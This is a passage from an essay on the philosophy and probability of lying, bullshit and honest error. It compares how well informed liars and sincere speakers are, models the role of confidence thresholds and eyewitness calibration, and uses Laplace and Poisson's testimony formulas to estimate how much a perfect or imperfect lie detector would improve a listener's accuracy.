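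A spokesman whose employer gives him a false statement that he can't check is harder to classify. Lewandowsky and colleagues recount how, after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, his press secretary wrongly stated that the crowd had been the largest ever. A spokesman in that position may believe the statement, in which case he is honestly mistaken and lowers *h*. If he suspects it is false and says it anyway, he is lying on a hunch about his employer, and he lowers *m* if such hunches are less reliable than other liars' beliefs. If he doesn't care whether it is true, he is bullshitting and is excluded from the comparison.

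Of the two spokesmen, only the suspicious one counts against the hypothesis, and there may be many more people like the trusting one, who supports it. A single well-informed liar can cause hundreds of honest mistakes if people believe him and repeat what he said. Bullshit can spread the same way. Briciu cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of an honest person who reads some bullshit, believes it and passes it on. She is making a sincere assertion, even though her source never cared whether it was true.

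### Where bullshitters belong

Frankfurt thinks people are bound to bullshit when they have to talk about things they don't understand, which happens often in public life and to ordinary citizens who feel they ought to have an opinion about everything. What they say may be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. A bullshitter who has no belief about his statement can't be right or wrong about it, so he affects neither *m* nor *h*. He may affect them later, though, if Frankfurt is right to suspect that too much bullshitting weakens a person's habit of paying attention to the facts. That would leave him worse informed when he next tries to tell the truth or to lie.

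But a bullshitter can also believe that his statement is false. Stokke and Fallis imagine a Fourth of July orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, though her extensive research has left her firmly believing it is untrue. She wants to look patriotic and doesn't mind whether her audience believes the story, so she is both bullshitting and lying. Frankfurt accepted in 2002 that this could happen, writing that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring about the truth but may also happen to know that it is false. The orator should count towards *m* because she asserts the opposite of what she believes, and she raises *m* if her research is good.

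Philosophers disagree about how many liars are like her. Fallis once argued that ordinary liars generally bullshit as well, since they care about making the sale or avoiding the dinner rather than about the truth. He and Stokke later defended the opposite view. They argued that Louise at least wants to settle whether it always rains in Chicago, even if with an answer she believes to be false, whereas the orator isn't interested in any question about Washington. Kenny Easwaran's account doesn't count Louise as a bullshitter either. On his view, a person who mainly wants others to believe her because they trust her honesty bullshits only if she has no belief either way.

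Stokke and Fallis (2025) explore a position in between, on which a speaker isn't guided by the truth if she would have said the same thing for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. Louise is both lying and bullshitting, because she would have talked about the rain to sell the umbrella either way. Jerry is only lying. If he really had been having dinner with his mother, he would have said so because it was true. Stokke and Fallis admit that Jerry's case depends on how one fills in the story. If his overriding aim is to stay away from Ben's house, he is arguably bullshitting too.

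All 200 planners in the lakes example say that the fishing is good. If they all say it just to get their friends to come, this test counts them all as bullshitters, including the 135 who believe it. Leaving out all bullshitters would then leave nobody to compare. It seems better to leave out only people who have no belief about what they assert, and to classify the rest by what they believe, as a lie detector would.

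Even that rule depends on what counts as lying, which is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Thomas Carson's view that a liar need not believe that his statement is false, as long as he doesn't believe that it is true. Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification but have no view on the matter. Suppose that 40 more people say that the fishing is good with no idea whether it is, and that half of them are wrong. If they count as liars, the share of lies that are false drops from 92% to 76%, even though the original 65 liars know as much as before.

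Briciu's definition of bullshit would change *h* instead. He thinks the bullshitter's main fault is carelessness about evidence, so someone can bullshit while sincerely trying to tell the truth. One of his examples is a parent who does her own "research" on the internet, decides not to vaccinate her children and tells anyone who asks that vaccines cause autism. She believes what she says, so she belongs among the sincere speakers, where she lowers *h*. Excluding speakers like her as bullshitters would make honest speakers look better informed only by removing some of the worst informed.

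Other bullshitters pay close attention to the truth. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) argues that the best-known philosophical accounts don't cover this "truth-tracking" bullshit, and mentions graphs that are literally accurate but present the data deceptively. Someone who publishes such a graph and believes its figures is making sincere, true assertions, so he raises *h* even though he leaves his readers worse off.

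### Honest speakers who check

A fisheries biologist who describes only the lakes she has surveyed will rarely say anything false about them. The more of the honest talk in a conversation comes from people like her, the higher *h* is, and no liar can be much more reliable than someone who has checked. Briciu describes what sets her apart with two of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which ask speakers to say only what they believe and to have adequate evidence for it. Briciu adds that how much evidence is adequate depends on the subject and the standards in force. The biologist follows both rules, while Lisa, if she has convinced herself about the fishing, follows only the rule about belief.

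Lewandowsky and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two styles of honest talk. In "fact-speaking", a speaker tries to describe the world accurately. In "belief-speaking", he tries to express his beliefs sincerely. The researchers analysed about four million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. They scored each tweet by how close its meaning was to sets of typical words, such as "feel", "guess" and "suppose" for belief-speaking and "analyze", "evidence" and "evaluate" for fact-speaking. They then compared these scores with ratings of the news sites the tweets linked to. The ratings came from NewsGuard, a company that scores sites on a 100-point scale based on journalistic standards, such as whether they regularly publish corrections.

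In both parties, tweets with more fact-speaking linked to better sources. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking went with a 12.8-point drop in source quality, but the researchers found no such pattern among Democrats.

If these styles reflect how politicians form their beliefs, the result suggests that a group's *h* depends less on how sincere its members are than on whether they look at evidence before they speak. But the study measured wording, and a politician can write "I feel" about something he doesn't feel. The ratings apply to whole news sites, and a low-rated site can carry an accurate story. Nobody checked whether each of the four million tweets was true or whether its author believed it.

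## How confidence in an assertion changes the comparison

How often honest speakers are right depends on how sure they have to be before they speak, and the same is true of liars. A fisheries biologist, for example, is accurate partly because she doesn't make claims about lakes she hasn't surveyed.

A speaker's credence is the strength of his belief, from 0 to 1. The confidence he expresses is how sure he sounds, and his accuracy is how often he is right. Thompson was sure about Cotton but wrong. A salesman who is 60% sure that a car will last the winter can say "definitely" and sound as sure as she did. Credence and accuracy match only in a calibrated speaker, who is right about 80% of the time when his credence is 0.8.

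### How sure people have to be before they speak

Suppose many people each favour one answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a shop was open last Sunday. They are calibrated, and their credences in their favoured answers range evenly from 0.5 to 1. The honest ones answer only if their credence is above 0.9. Those who answer have an average credence of 0.95, so 95% of their answers are true. The liars assert the opposite of what they believe, however unsure they are. Their average credence is 0.75, so 75% of their lies are false.

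When *h* is 0.95 and *m* is 0.75, the asymmetry hypothesis fails by a wide margin. If instead liars lie only when their confidence is above 0.9, and honest people give whichever answer seems more likely to them, then *h* is 0.75 and *m* is 0.95, and the hypothesis holds by the same margin.

In this model, people who speak only when their credence is above a threshold *t* have an average credence of (1 + *t*)/2, so *m* exceeds *h* by half as much as the liars' threshold exceeds the honest speakers'. In the neutral case, where *m* equals *h*, the two thresholds are the same. If credences were less evenly distributed, the size of the gap would change but not its direction, because leaving out the least sure members of a group can't lower its average credence.

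All this assumes that people are right more often when they are surer. They usually are, though by less than they think, and they tend to be overconfident both about events they have witnessed and about general knowledge. The last column of the table is for an invented group of overconfident people, who are right 74% of the time when they are 90% sure and 80% of the time when they are certain.

| Honest speakers' threshold | Liars' threshold | If calibrated | If overconfident |
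|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | *h* = 0.95, *m* = 0.75 | *h* = 0.77, *m* = 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | *h* = 0.85, *m* = 0.85 | *h* = 0.71, *m* = 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | *h* = 0.75, *m* = 0.95 | *h* = 0.65, *m* = 0.77 |

Overconfidence reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the thresholds wouldn't matter at all.

It is hard to tell whether liars or honest speakers have the higher threshold in real life, because people who stay silent don't reveal what they would have said. The difference surely varies with the situation. A student who loses nothing by guessing in an exam will give answers he barely believes, but an engineer signing off a bridge won't. A man selling a car may lie about the engine when he only suspects a fault. For lies like Jerry's about his dinner plans, the threshold hardly matters, because the liar has no doubt about the truth.

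### Lying without being sure

The liars in this model include people who think it only slightly more likely than not that their statements are false. The traditional definition, which requires a liar to believe his statement is false, leaves it unclear whether they are lying. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, gives the example of a politician, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain it has none, he is lying. If he thinks it probably has them, he is overstating his case but not lying. But if he thinks it probably has none, he seems to be lying even though he doesn't fully believe his statement is false.

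Thomas Carson once proposed that a liar must believe his statement to be false or probably false. Marsili objects that this threshold is arbitrary. If "probably" requires a credence of 0.75, George would not be lying if he said there were weapons while 60% sure that there were none, even though he would think his statement more likely false than true. Marsili finds Carson's looser definition too broad because it also counts people who have no opinion on the matter as liars. Marsili's own condition, which lies between the two, is that a liar is more confident that his statement is false than that it is true.

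The choice of definition again affects *m*. If the liars in the model lie at any credence, all of them count under Marsili's condition and *m* is 0.75. Only those who are at least 75% sure meet Carson's stricter condition, which raises *m* to 0.875.

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, wants to drop the belief requirement altogether. He compares it to defining theft as taking at least $100, even though taking $40 is the same kind of wrong on a smaller scale. In his view, liars are blameworthy because they expect to make the listener's credences less accurate. He imagines a speaker who is 51% sure of a claim and a trusting listener who is 50% sure. The speaker asserts the claim flatly, and the listener's credence rises to 80%. By the speaker's estimate, the listener was almost exactly right before and is now much too confident. Krauss therefore requires only that a liar expect the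 listener's credences to become less accurate if she trusts him.

A listener whose credence moves from 0.5 to 0.8 ends up further from the speaker's credence if the speaker's is below 0.65. So people who state an answer they believe with a credence between 0.5 and 0.65 meet Krauss's requirement, even though slightly more than half of what they say is true if they are calibrated. If they count as liars, *m* no longer measures how often liars' beliefs are right, because these people say what they think is more likely to be true.

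*Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) also gives counterexamples to the requirement. Suppose a speaker who is certain of something denies it to a listener who is already certain that it is false. He can't make her belief any less accurate, but he is plainly lying. Suppose instead that both are 80% sure of a claim and the speaker asserts it. He may expect the listener to become too confident, so he meets the requirement even though he is trying to tell the truth.

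Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, adds that a requirement that misses some lies can't explain what is wrong with lying in general. He thinks lying is wrong because it breaks a rule of sincerity, and that the breach is worse the surer the speaker is that his statement is false. He keeps Krauss's expected damage as a measure of how bad an attempt to deceive is. Most lies involve such an attempt, but he treats it as a separate fault.

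Marsili's condition suits the comparison between liars and honest speakers better, because it sorts people by the answer they favour, and *m* and *h* measure how often that answer is right. But Krauss has a point that his 51% speaker misleads the listener by not mentioning his doubts.

### The magician's coins

A lie that the speaker thinks might be true is less likely to leave the listener with a false belief than one the speaker is sure is false, because it is more likely to turn out true. But in *Lying more or less*, Borut Trpin and two colleagues argue that such lies do more damage in the long run. In their example, a weatherman who wants an empty golf course forecasts rain although he is 70% sure of sun. Sometimes it does rain, which keeps his audience's trust. When it doesn't, he can say that nobody gets every forecast right.

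To explore the idea, they simulated a game with 11 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A magician picks a coin and tosses it 500 times, predicting the result before each toss. The player must work out which coin it is from the tosses and the predictions. She starts with no preference among the coins and a trust of 0.5 in the magician. After *n* predictions, of which *c* were correct, her trust is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). At 0.5 she ignores his prediction, above 0.5 she leans towards it, and below 0.5 she leans towards the opposite.

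In the simplest version, the magician always predicts the less likely side. If the coin always lands heads, "tails" is an outright lie. If it lands heads 80% of the time, "tails" is a graded lie, and the prediction comes true one time in five. If the coin is fair, he has no view either way, so his prediction is closer to bullshit.

Trpin and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times and measured how far the player's credences were from the truth. Outright lies and bullshit did little harm, because she soon learned to reverse the lies and ignore the bullshit. The damage was worst with coins that landed heads about 70% or 80% of the time. Across all the coins and rates of lying, players who faced this style of lying failed to become even 50% sure of the right coin in 19% of cases. Players who ignored the magician always became at least 50% sure.

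Much of this damage seems to come from how the player interprets the predictions. With the 80% coin, her trust settles near 0.2. The model's formula then gives the prediction "tails" a probability of 0.68 if she has the 80% coin and 0.74 if she has the 90% coin, so each "tails" shifts her belief slightly towards the wrong coin. She treats every repetition as new evidence, although this magician would say "tails" every time with either coin. After hundreds of rounds, these small shifts can outweigh the tosses she has seen.

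She does much better when the predictions vary. In another version, the magician tosses the coin in secret, predicts the opposite of what he saw, and then tosses it again in front of her. She failed to become 95% sure of the right coin in about 7% of these cases, compared with 44% in the simple version.

Honest predictions also hurt the player about as much as graded lies. If the magician sincerely predicts heads for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the player's trust settles near 0.7 instead of 0.3, and her calculations come out almost the same. So the simulation gives no reason to fear a half-sure liar more than a half-sure honest speaker. In both cases, the harm comes from putting too much weight on flat statements about uncertain events.

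The ranking of lies held up when the researchers made the player trust the magician for the first 5 to 50 rounds, as people tend to do with strangers. But it depended on the magician lying nearly all the time. When he lied in about 60% of rounds, the player mostly ignored him and came to little harm. She could also check every prediction immediately, and the researchers acknowledge that a listener who can't may go on trusting a liar for much longer. The outright lie would then presumably do the most damage, because it never comes true.

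### Sounding surer than one is

Speakers can avoid some of this harm by saying how sure they are, but they can be insincere about that too. Marsili imagines that George is 75% sure that Iraq has the weapons. He could say that it "certainly" has them or that "perhaps" it does. If "certainly" stands for a credence of 1 and "perhaps" for 0.5, both misstate his credence by 0.25, but "certainly" seems less honest. Marsili thinks this is because the words also change how much responsibility a speaker takes. "Certainly" commits George more firmly than a plain statement would. "Perhaps" may commit him to so little that he is only supposing, not asserting, that Iraq has the weapons.

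A speaker can therefore sincerely give the answer he favours while lying about how confident he is in it. Someone who is 60% sure that the shop was open might say, "I'm 90% sure it was open." His answer about the shop still counts towards *h*, because he favours that answer.

It is less clear how sure a speaker claims to be when he simply says, "It was open." Marsili thinks that someone who is 75% sure may mislead people by saying this but isn't lying. The rule that people should assert only what they know is stricter. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defended it in a 2000 book, and Turri considers it established. A speaker who is only 75% sure presumably doesn't know, so by this rule he should hedge or keep quiet.

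Honest speakers who followed the knowledge rule would have a high confidence threshold for making an assertion. Liars are breaking the rule anyway, so it gives them no reason to wait until they are sure. In the threshold model, the rule therefore counts against the asymmetry hypothesis, even though some defenders of the rule use it to argue that liars must know the truth.

But people can't always tell whether they are following the rule. In one of Turri's experiments, a manager called Mario checks whether his company employs a Rosanna Winchester, and finds her name on a staff list that he knows is extremely accurate. The vast majority of participants said Mario should believe she works there when the story ended with the list being right, but only a very small minority said so when the list was wrong. Turri concludes that the rules for belief probably require truth, as he thinks the rule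 for assertion does. In his view, a reasonable but false assertion breaks the rule, but people excuse the speaker.

Mario has the same evidence in both versions, so he can't use the difference between them to decide whether to speak. He can only wait until his evidence is good, and a company whose employees were all this careful would still make a few honest mistakes. Turri has considered a milder view, on which justified belief is enough to make an assertion permissible and knowledge makes it good, but he thinks his experiments removed the main reason for it. Marsili (2017) holds in *You don't say!* that assertions aim at truth but that no rule forbids asserting a falsehood. Either way, a rule for assertion at most sets the threshold an honest speaker should meet, and people often speak on weaker grounds.

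### Confident witnesses

An eyewitness who is confident but wrong can send an innocent person to prison. The US legal system increasingly accepts that a witness's confidence reveals little about whether she picked the right person. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, think this view was reasonable when police commonly used questionable procedures. But after more than 30 years of research into how to run a lineup, they find that confidence and accuracy are strongly related when police run the lineup properly. They warn that poor procedure can make even a confident identification unreliable.

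In the threshold model, detectives who acted only on confident identifications from well-run lineups would be raising *h*. They would have to record the witness's confidence at the time, because some witnesses who hesitated at the lineup were certain by the trial, and their inflated confidence contributed to wrongful convictions. Even if sincere, their certainty in court no longer reflected how well they had recognized the suspect.

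Other researchers think confidence is useful more widely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a commentary by Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund, who draw on the same analyses. They argue that confidence can indicate accuracy even after a flawed lineup, and that jurors may learn more from a witness's confidence than from whether the police followed the best procedure.

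A single confident mistake like Thompson's doesn't settle whether confidence is a good guide to accuracy. If witnesses who are 95% sure are right 95% of the time, one in 20 of them still picks the wrong person. Witnesses can also be poorly calibrated even when confidence and accuracy are strongly related. If those who said they were 70% sure were right half the time, and those who said they were certain were right 80% of the time, their confidence would be a useful guide, but both groups would be overconfident.

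Listeners take some account of whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on witnesses who make mistakes. According to the British Psychological Society, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

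In two experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, participants chose between opposing witnesses to an accident. They relied on a witness's confidence until they had evidence of how well it matched the witness's accuracy, and then they relied on the match. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone was enough to explain whom participants believed. Young children don't seem to take the match into account. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy to judge informants, as adults did, but only adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

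A lie detector that could read degrees of belief would show whether a witness who says "I'm 90% sure" really has a credence of 0.9. Bodily signs may carry some of this information. In *The body knows what the mind does not*, participants tried to convince someone that they had achieved great results. They were more physiologically aroused when lying than when telling the truth, and their arousal fell in between when they were uncertain. That might reflect their credence, or just the discomfort of not knowing how they had done.

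Even a perfect reading of the witness's credence wouldn't show whether she is right nine times out of ten when she feels 90% sure. That takes a fairly long record of her earlier claims. A calibrated person who makes ten separate claims at 90% has about a 7% chance of getting three or more wrong, and someone who is right only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. Few eyewitnesses have to identify more than one criminal, so a court has to rely on how often other witnesses were right when they were equally sure and the police ran the lineup in the same way.

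## How much truth a reliable lie detector would yield

A court that knows how often equally confident witnesses are right must still allow for the chance that this one is lying. French mathematicians combined the risks of error and lying in a single formula about two hundred years ago. A small change to that formula shows how much a lie detector would help.

### Mistaken witnesses and lying ones

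Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), imagines that someone draws a ticket from an urn of numbered tickets and a witness announces its number. The witness may have misread the ticket, and he may want to deceive, so there are four cases. An honest witness who read the ticket correctly announces the right number. If he is honest but misread it, or read it correctly but lies, he announces a wrong one. A witness who misread the ticket and also lies will avoid the number he believes was drawn, and he may announce the right one by accident.

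Siméon-Denis Poisson (1837), in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*, set up the same problem with numbered balls. He wrote *u* for the probability that the witness is not mistaken and *v* for the probability that he does not wish to deceive. If the urn holds *n* balls, each with a different number, the announcement is true with probability

*uv* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)/(*n* − 1).

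The first term is for the honest witness who is right. The second is for the mistaken liar, who chooses among *n* − 1 numbers and so has one chance in *n* − 1 of picking the right one. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that being mistaken is independent of wanting to deceive. The formula also assumes that lies and mistakes fall on the wrong numbers at random.

With only two possible answers, the second term becomes (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*). As Poisson points out, a mistaken liar must then tell the truth, because the only answer he doesn't believe is the right one. With three answers, his chance of telling the truth is one in two, and with 1,000 it is negligible. Ibbieta's accidental truth about the cemetery was surprising because Gris could have been hiding in many other places.

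Poisson uses the same *u* for honest and lying witnesses, so he assumes they are equally well informed. To avoid that assumption, we need separate figures, *h* for honest speakers and *m* for liars. Poisson's assumption is then the neutral case, in which *m* equals *h*. If *s* is the share of sincere assertions, an answer to a yes-or-no question is true with probability *sh* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*).

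Antoine Augustin Cournot (1843), in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, accepted the distinction between error and lying in theory but called it "barely useful in practice", because nobody could measure the chances of each separately. A perfect lie detector would remove much of this difficulty. Running it on many claims would give *s*, and checking the sincere claims and the lies separately against the facts would give *h* and *m*. But no detector could remove Cournot's other objection, that the same honest person is more reliable about some kinds of fact than others, since prejudice, party feeling and a love of the marvellous lead witnesses astray. The values of *s*, *h* and *m* therefore hold only for a particular kind of claim.

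### Believing the honest and reversing the lies

Suppose a listener hears answers to yes-or-no questions and has no other evidence. If he believes every answer, he is right whenever an honest speaker is right or a liar is mistaken, which has the probability just given. With a perfect detector, he can believe the sincere answers and reverse the lies, concluding that the shop was shut when a liar says it was open. He is then right with probability *sh* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

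The table shows what happens with 100 answers if 80% are sincere (*s* = 0.8), honest speakers are right 85% of the time (*h* = 0.85) and liars' beliefs are right 95% of the time (*m* = 0.95).

| | Answers | Listener right if he believes everything | Listener right with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 80 | 68 | 68 |
| Lies | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 87 |

The detector raises the listener's accuracy from 69% to 87%. In general, the gain is (1 − *s*)*m* − (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*), or (1 − *s*)(2*m* − 1). It doesn't depend on *h*, because the listener believes the sincere answers with or without the detector. If honest speakers were right 99% of the time, and so knew more than the liars, his accuracy would rise from 80% to 98%, the same gain of 18 percentage points.

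So the detector helps this listener whenever *m* is above one half, even if the asymmetry hypothesis is false. This condition is much weaker than the hypothesis, and lies about the speaker's own actions should easily meet it.

The hypothesis affects the errors that remain. In the example, the listener is still wrong about 13 answers, of which 12 are honest mistakes and one is a lie that happened to be true, which he wrongly reversed. Honest mistakes would make up most of the errors (12 of 15) even if *m* were also 0.85, because there are four times as many sincere answers as lies. The error rates are more revealing, because the listener is wrong about 15% of the sincere answers but only 5% of the lies. He can therefore be surer of the truth after catching a liar than after hearing an honest speaker.

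If *m* is below one half, reversing lies makes a listener less accurate. In the town where deniers were ashamed to admit that they didn't believe HIV causes AIDS, 49 of 1,000 people lied, and 40 of the liars were deniers who gave the correct medical view. A listener who believed everybody would be right about 931 of the 1,000 statements. A listener who used a perfect detector and reversed the lies would be right about only 900, and would do better to ignore the detector or use it only to identify the secret deniers.

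### Listeners who start out suspicious

A detective who expects most suspects to lie may disbelieve all of them. He is then right when an honest speaker is mistaken or a liar's belief is correct, which has probability *s*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *s*)*m*. A perfect detector would raise his accuracy by *s*(2*h* − 1), to *sh* + (1 − *s*)*m*, the same as for anyone else who uses it.

The gain from the detector no longer depends on *m*, because the detective was already reversing the lies. The detector helps him by identifying the honest people he would have disbelieved. If only 30% of answers are sincere, with *h* and *m* as before, he is right 71% of the time when he disbelieves everyone and 92% of the time when he uses the detector.

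A lie detector adds the most accuracy when people's answers are least informative without it. With these values of *h* and *m*, that happens when about 56% of answers are sincere. Either believing every answer or disbelieving every answer then gives the truth half the time, and a perfect detector raises accuracy to 89%.

A cautious listener may not want to act on the opposite of a lie, so he can discard the lies and keep only the sincere answers. In the first example, he would keep 80 of the 100 answers, and 85% of these would be true. His accuracy can't exceed *h*, however much the liars know, because he doesn't use their answers.

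### Other evidence and other witnesses

Listeners usually have some idea of the truth before anyone speaks. Poisson allows for this with a version of what is now called Bayes' theorem. Let *q* be the probability of a fact before the testimony, and let *p* be the probability that the witness doesn't mislead us, whether on purpose or by mistake. After he has testified to the fact, its probability is

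*pq*/[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

Once a perfect detector has shown that the witness is sincere, he can be wrong only by honest mistake, and *p* becomes *h*. Suppose *h* is 0.85 and the fact had a probability of 1% before he testified. His testimony raises it to about 5%, so he is still probably wrong. Poisson likewise says that when a witness reports an event that breaks the laws of nature, his fallibility is reason enough to doubt his report, even if he is honest. Poisson adds that we should distrust our own senses in such a case.

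Under Poisson's formulas, the testimonies of two equally reliable witnesses cancel out when they contradict each other. If one is more reliable than the other, a detector that passes both can still help a great deal. Testing Thompson alone would have strengthened the case against Ronald Cotton, but a perfect detector would also have passed Cotton when he denied the rape.

Suppose that sincere identifications like hers are right 85% of the time and that men who sincerely say whether they committed a rape are right 99% of the time. If the jury began by thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, the two results together would lower the probability of guilt to about 5%. Even if the other evidence had made the jury 90% sure of his guilt, the probability would fall to about 34%. The calculation assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent, which is reasonable here because Cotton did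 not need to recognize a face to know what he had done.

A witness who only repeats what someone told him is a harder case. Suppose five people pass along the answer to a yes-or-no question. The first saw the event, and each of the others knows only what the previous person said. Each has a 95% chance (*u*) of seeing or hearing correctly and, independently, a 95% chance (*v*) of reporting honestly. In Poisson's model, each person multiplies the answer's advantage over a coin toss by (2*u* − 1)(2*v* − 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After five people, the answer is right about 67% of the time.

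A perfect detector removes the factor of 0.9 for lying at each link where someone uses it. If the listener can test only the last person, accuracy rises to just 69%, because the machine shows what that person heard, not whether the earlier people were honest. Testing all five raises it to about 80%. Misperceptions still accumulate, so a long enough chain carries almost no information even if everyone in it is honest.

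### When the detector makes mistakes

Now suppose the detector catches 80% of lies but also flags 10% of sincere answers. With *s*, *h* and *m* as in the first example, it sorts 100 answers as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 16 | 4 |
| Sincere answers | 8 | 72 |
| All answers | 24 | 76 |
| Answers that are false | 16.4 | 14.6 |

About 68% of the flagged answers are false, and about 81% of the others are true. A listener who believes the unflagged answers and reverses the flagged ones is right about 78% of the time. That is 9 points better than believing everything, and half the gain a perfect detector would give.

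A third of the flagged answers are sincere, although the detector flags only one sincere answer in ten. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, explains this sort of calculation with odds. Before the test, the odds that an answer is a lie are 1 to 4. The detector is eight times as likely to flag a lie as a sincere answer, so a flag multiplies these odds by eight and makes them 2 to 1. The paper also treats a report of an event as a separate step from the event itself. Similarly, a flag is evidence that the speaker is lying, and the lie is in turn evidence that the statement is false. Two thirds of the flagged answers are lies, of which 95% are false, and one third are sincere, of which 15% are false, so 68% of all flagged answers are false.

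The value of *h*, which made no difference to the gain from a perfect detector, now matters. Let *d* be the share of lies that the machine catches and *f* the share of sincere answers that it wrongly flags. Compared with believing everything, reversing the flagged answers changes the listener's accuracy by

(1 − *s*)*d*(2*m* − 1) − *sf*(2*h* − 1).

In the example he gains 14.4 points from the lies and loses 5.6 from the honest answers that he reverses by mistake. He loses more from each false alarm when honest speakers are better informed. If *h* were 0.99, his net gain would fall from 8.8 points to 6.6.

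False alarms do the most damage when lying is rare. *Lie detectors and epistemic duty*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, describes a machine that labels every statement a lie. It catches all the liars, but if one person in 100 is lying, only 1% of its accusations are correct. The detector in the example is far better, but if only one answer in 100 were a lie, about 93% of the answers it flagged would come from honest speakers and 79% would be true. With these figures, the listener should stop reversing flagged answers once lies make up less than about 9% of all answers. The flags might still help him decide which answers to check first.

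Real polygraphs may be worse. In the reviews the post quotes, the share of innocent suspects wrongly classified as guilty ranges from 11% to 47%. At 47%, a listener who reversed the flagged answers in the first example would do worse than one who trusted every answer.

These figures all depend on the assumption that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the speaker is lying, not on whether he is right. Suppose instead that honest people who are unsure look nervous, so that only half of the eight sincere answers the machine flags are right. Then 80% of the flagged answers are false, and the listener's overall accuracy rises to 83%. If the machine flagged mainly liars who doubted their own beliefs, the flagged lies would be true more often than 5% of the time, and the listener would gain less by reversing them.

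Testing the same answer twice raises a similar problem. If the second test were independent of the first, two flags would multiply the odds of a lie by 64, from 1:4 to 16:1, so about 94% of the people flagged twice would be lying. But a man who sweats under questioning will probably sweat again an hour later. If the second flag only repeats the first, the odds stay at the 2:1 reached after the first flag. Cournot made much the same objection to the way earlier mathematicians combined testimonies, which he thought treated connected facts as independent.

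### One ball out of a thousand

A lie in answer to a yes-or-no question gives away the speaker's belief, because there is only one other answer. Most questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose someone has drawn one of 1,000 numbered balls and the listener asks which one. As before, 80% of speakers are sincere. Sincere speakers are right about which ball was drawn 85% of the time, and liars 95% of the time. Liars name a ball at random from the 999 they don't believe was drawn.

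If a listener believes everyone, they are right about 68% of the time. If a perfect detector passes an answer, the chance that the answer is true rises to 85%. But if the detector exposes a lie, the listener learns almost nothing about which ball it was. The chance that it was the ball the liar named falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000, while the chance for each of the other 999 rises very slightly, to just over 1 in 1,000.

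So the detector raises the listener's accuracy only from 68.00% to 68.02%, compared with a gain of 18 points on yes-or-no questions. He gains almost nothing from the liars' greater knowledge, but the detector is still useful because he can use it to tell which answers to trust.

A detector may likewise show that the warehouse suspect's alibi is a lie, because he believes he wasn't at his sister's on Friday night, but not where he was. He could have been in the warehouse, with a lover, or at another burglary across town. The lie is evidence of his guilt only to the extent that a guilty man would be more likely to tell it than an innocent one with something else to hide, even if it seems to confirm a theory the detective already has.

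Lies reveal more if the liar doesn't choose them at random. Laplace warned that a witness may confuse tickets that look alike or have a motive for naming a particular one. A liar who always adds one to the number he believes is correct reveals that number to a listener who knows his habit and detects the lie.

Motive also affects how likely a statement is to be true before anyone uses a detector. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace considers a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten but has an interest in announcing number 79. He calculates that this interest can reduce the chance that 79 came out to at most 10/121, or about 8%. If the witness saw the number clearly and passed a perfect detector, we could be certain that 79 came out. We would therefore learn far more from the detector here than with a witness who has nothing to gain from any particular number.

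Without a machine, the listener can ask a second witness. In another of the essay's examples, two witnesses who tell the truth nine times and seven times in ten both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. The probability that they are right is 21/22 if the urn held only two numbers and 2079/2080 if it held 100, because two liars who haven't conferred will seldom choose the same wrong number out of so many. A detector would add little to their agreement. It would help if the witnesses might have agreed on a story beforehand, but it would pass two honest people who had misread the same smudged ticket.

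### Asking ten questions

The listener can recover what the liar knows by replacing the open question with a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the speaker believes the number is 700, and the listener first asks whether it is above 500. If the speaker says no, the detector flags the lie, and the listener keeps the numbers from 501 to 1,000. The listener then asks whether the number is above 750. If the speaker says no again, he is telling the truth, and the numbers from 501 to 750 remain. Each answer cuts the possibilities roughly in half, so ten answers are enough to reduce 1,000 balls to one.

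A perfect detector would identify the ball from its readings alone, even if the speaker said yes to every question. He couldn't escape by falsely claiming not to know, because the detector would flag that as a lie too. Yes-or-no questions also deal with people who mislead by telling the truth. Mary could truthfully say that Valentino had been ill for two weeks, but if John had insisted on a yes or no to whether she had seen Valentino, she would have had to lie or admit that she had.

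All ten answers come from the same belief, so they don't bring ten separate chances of a mistake. An honest speaker who misread the number as 700 will answer every question as if it were 700, and the questioning will recover that mistaken belief. If honest speakers are right about the ball 85% of the time and liars 95% of the time, the questions identify the right ball at those same rates. The listener's overall accuracy is therefore 87%, as it was for a single yes-or-no question.

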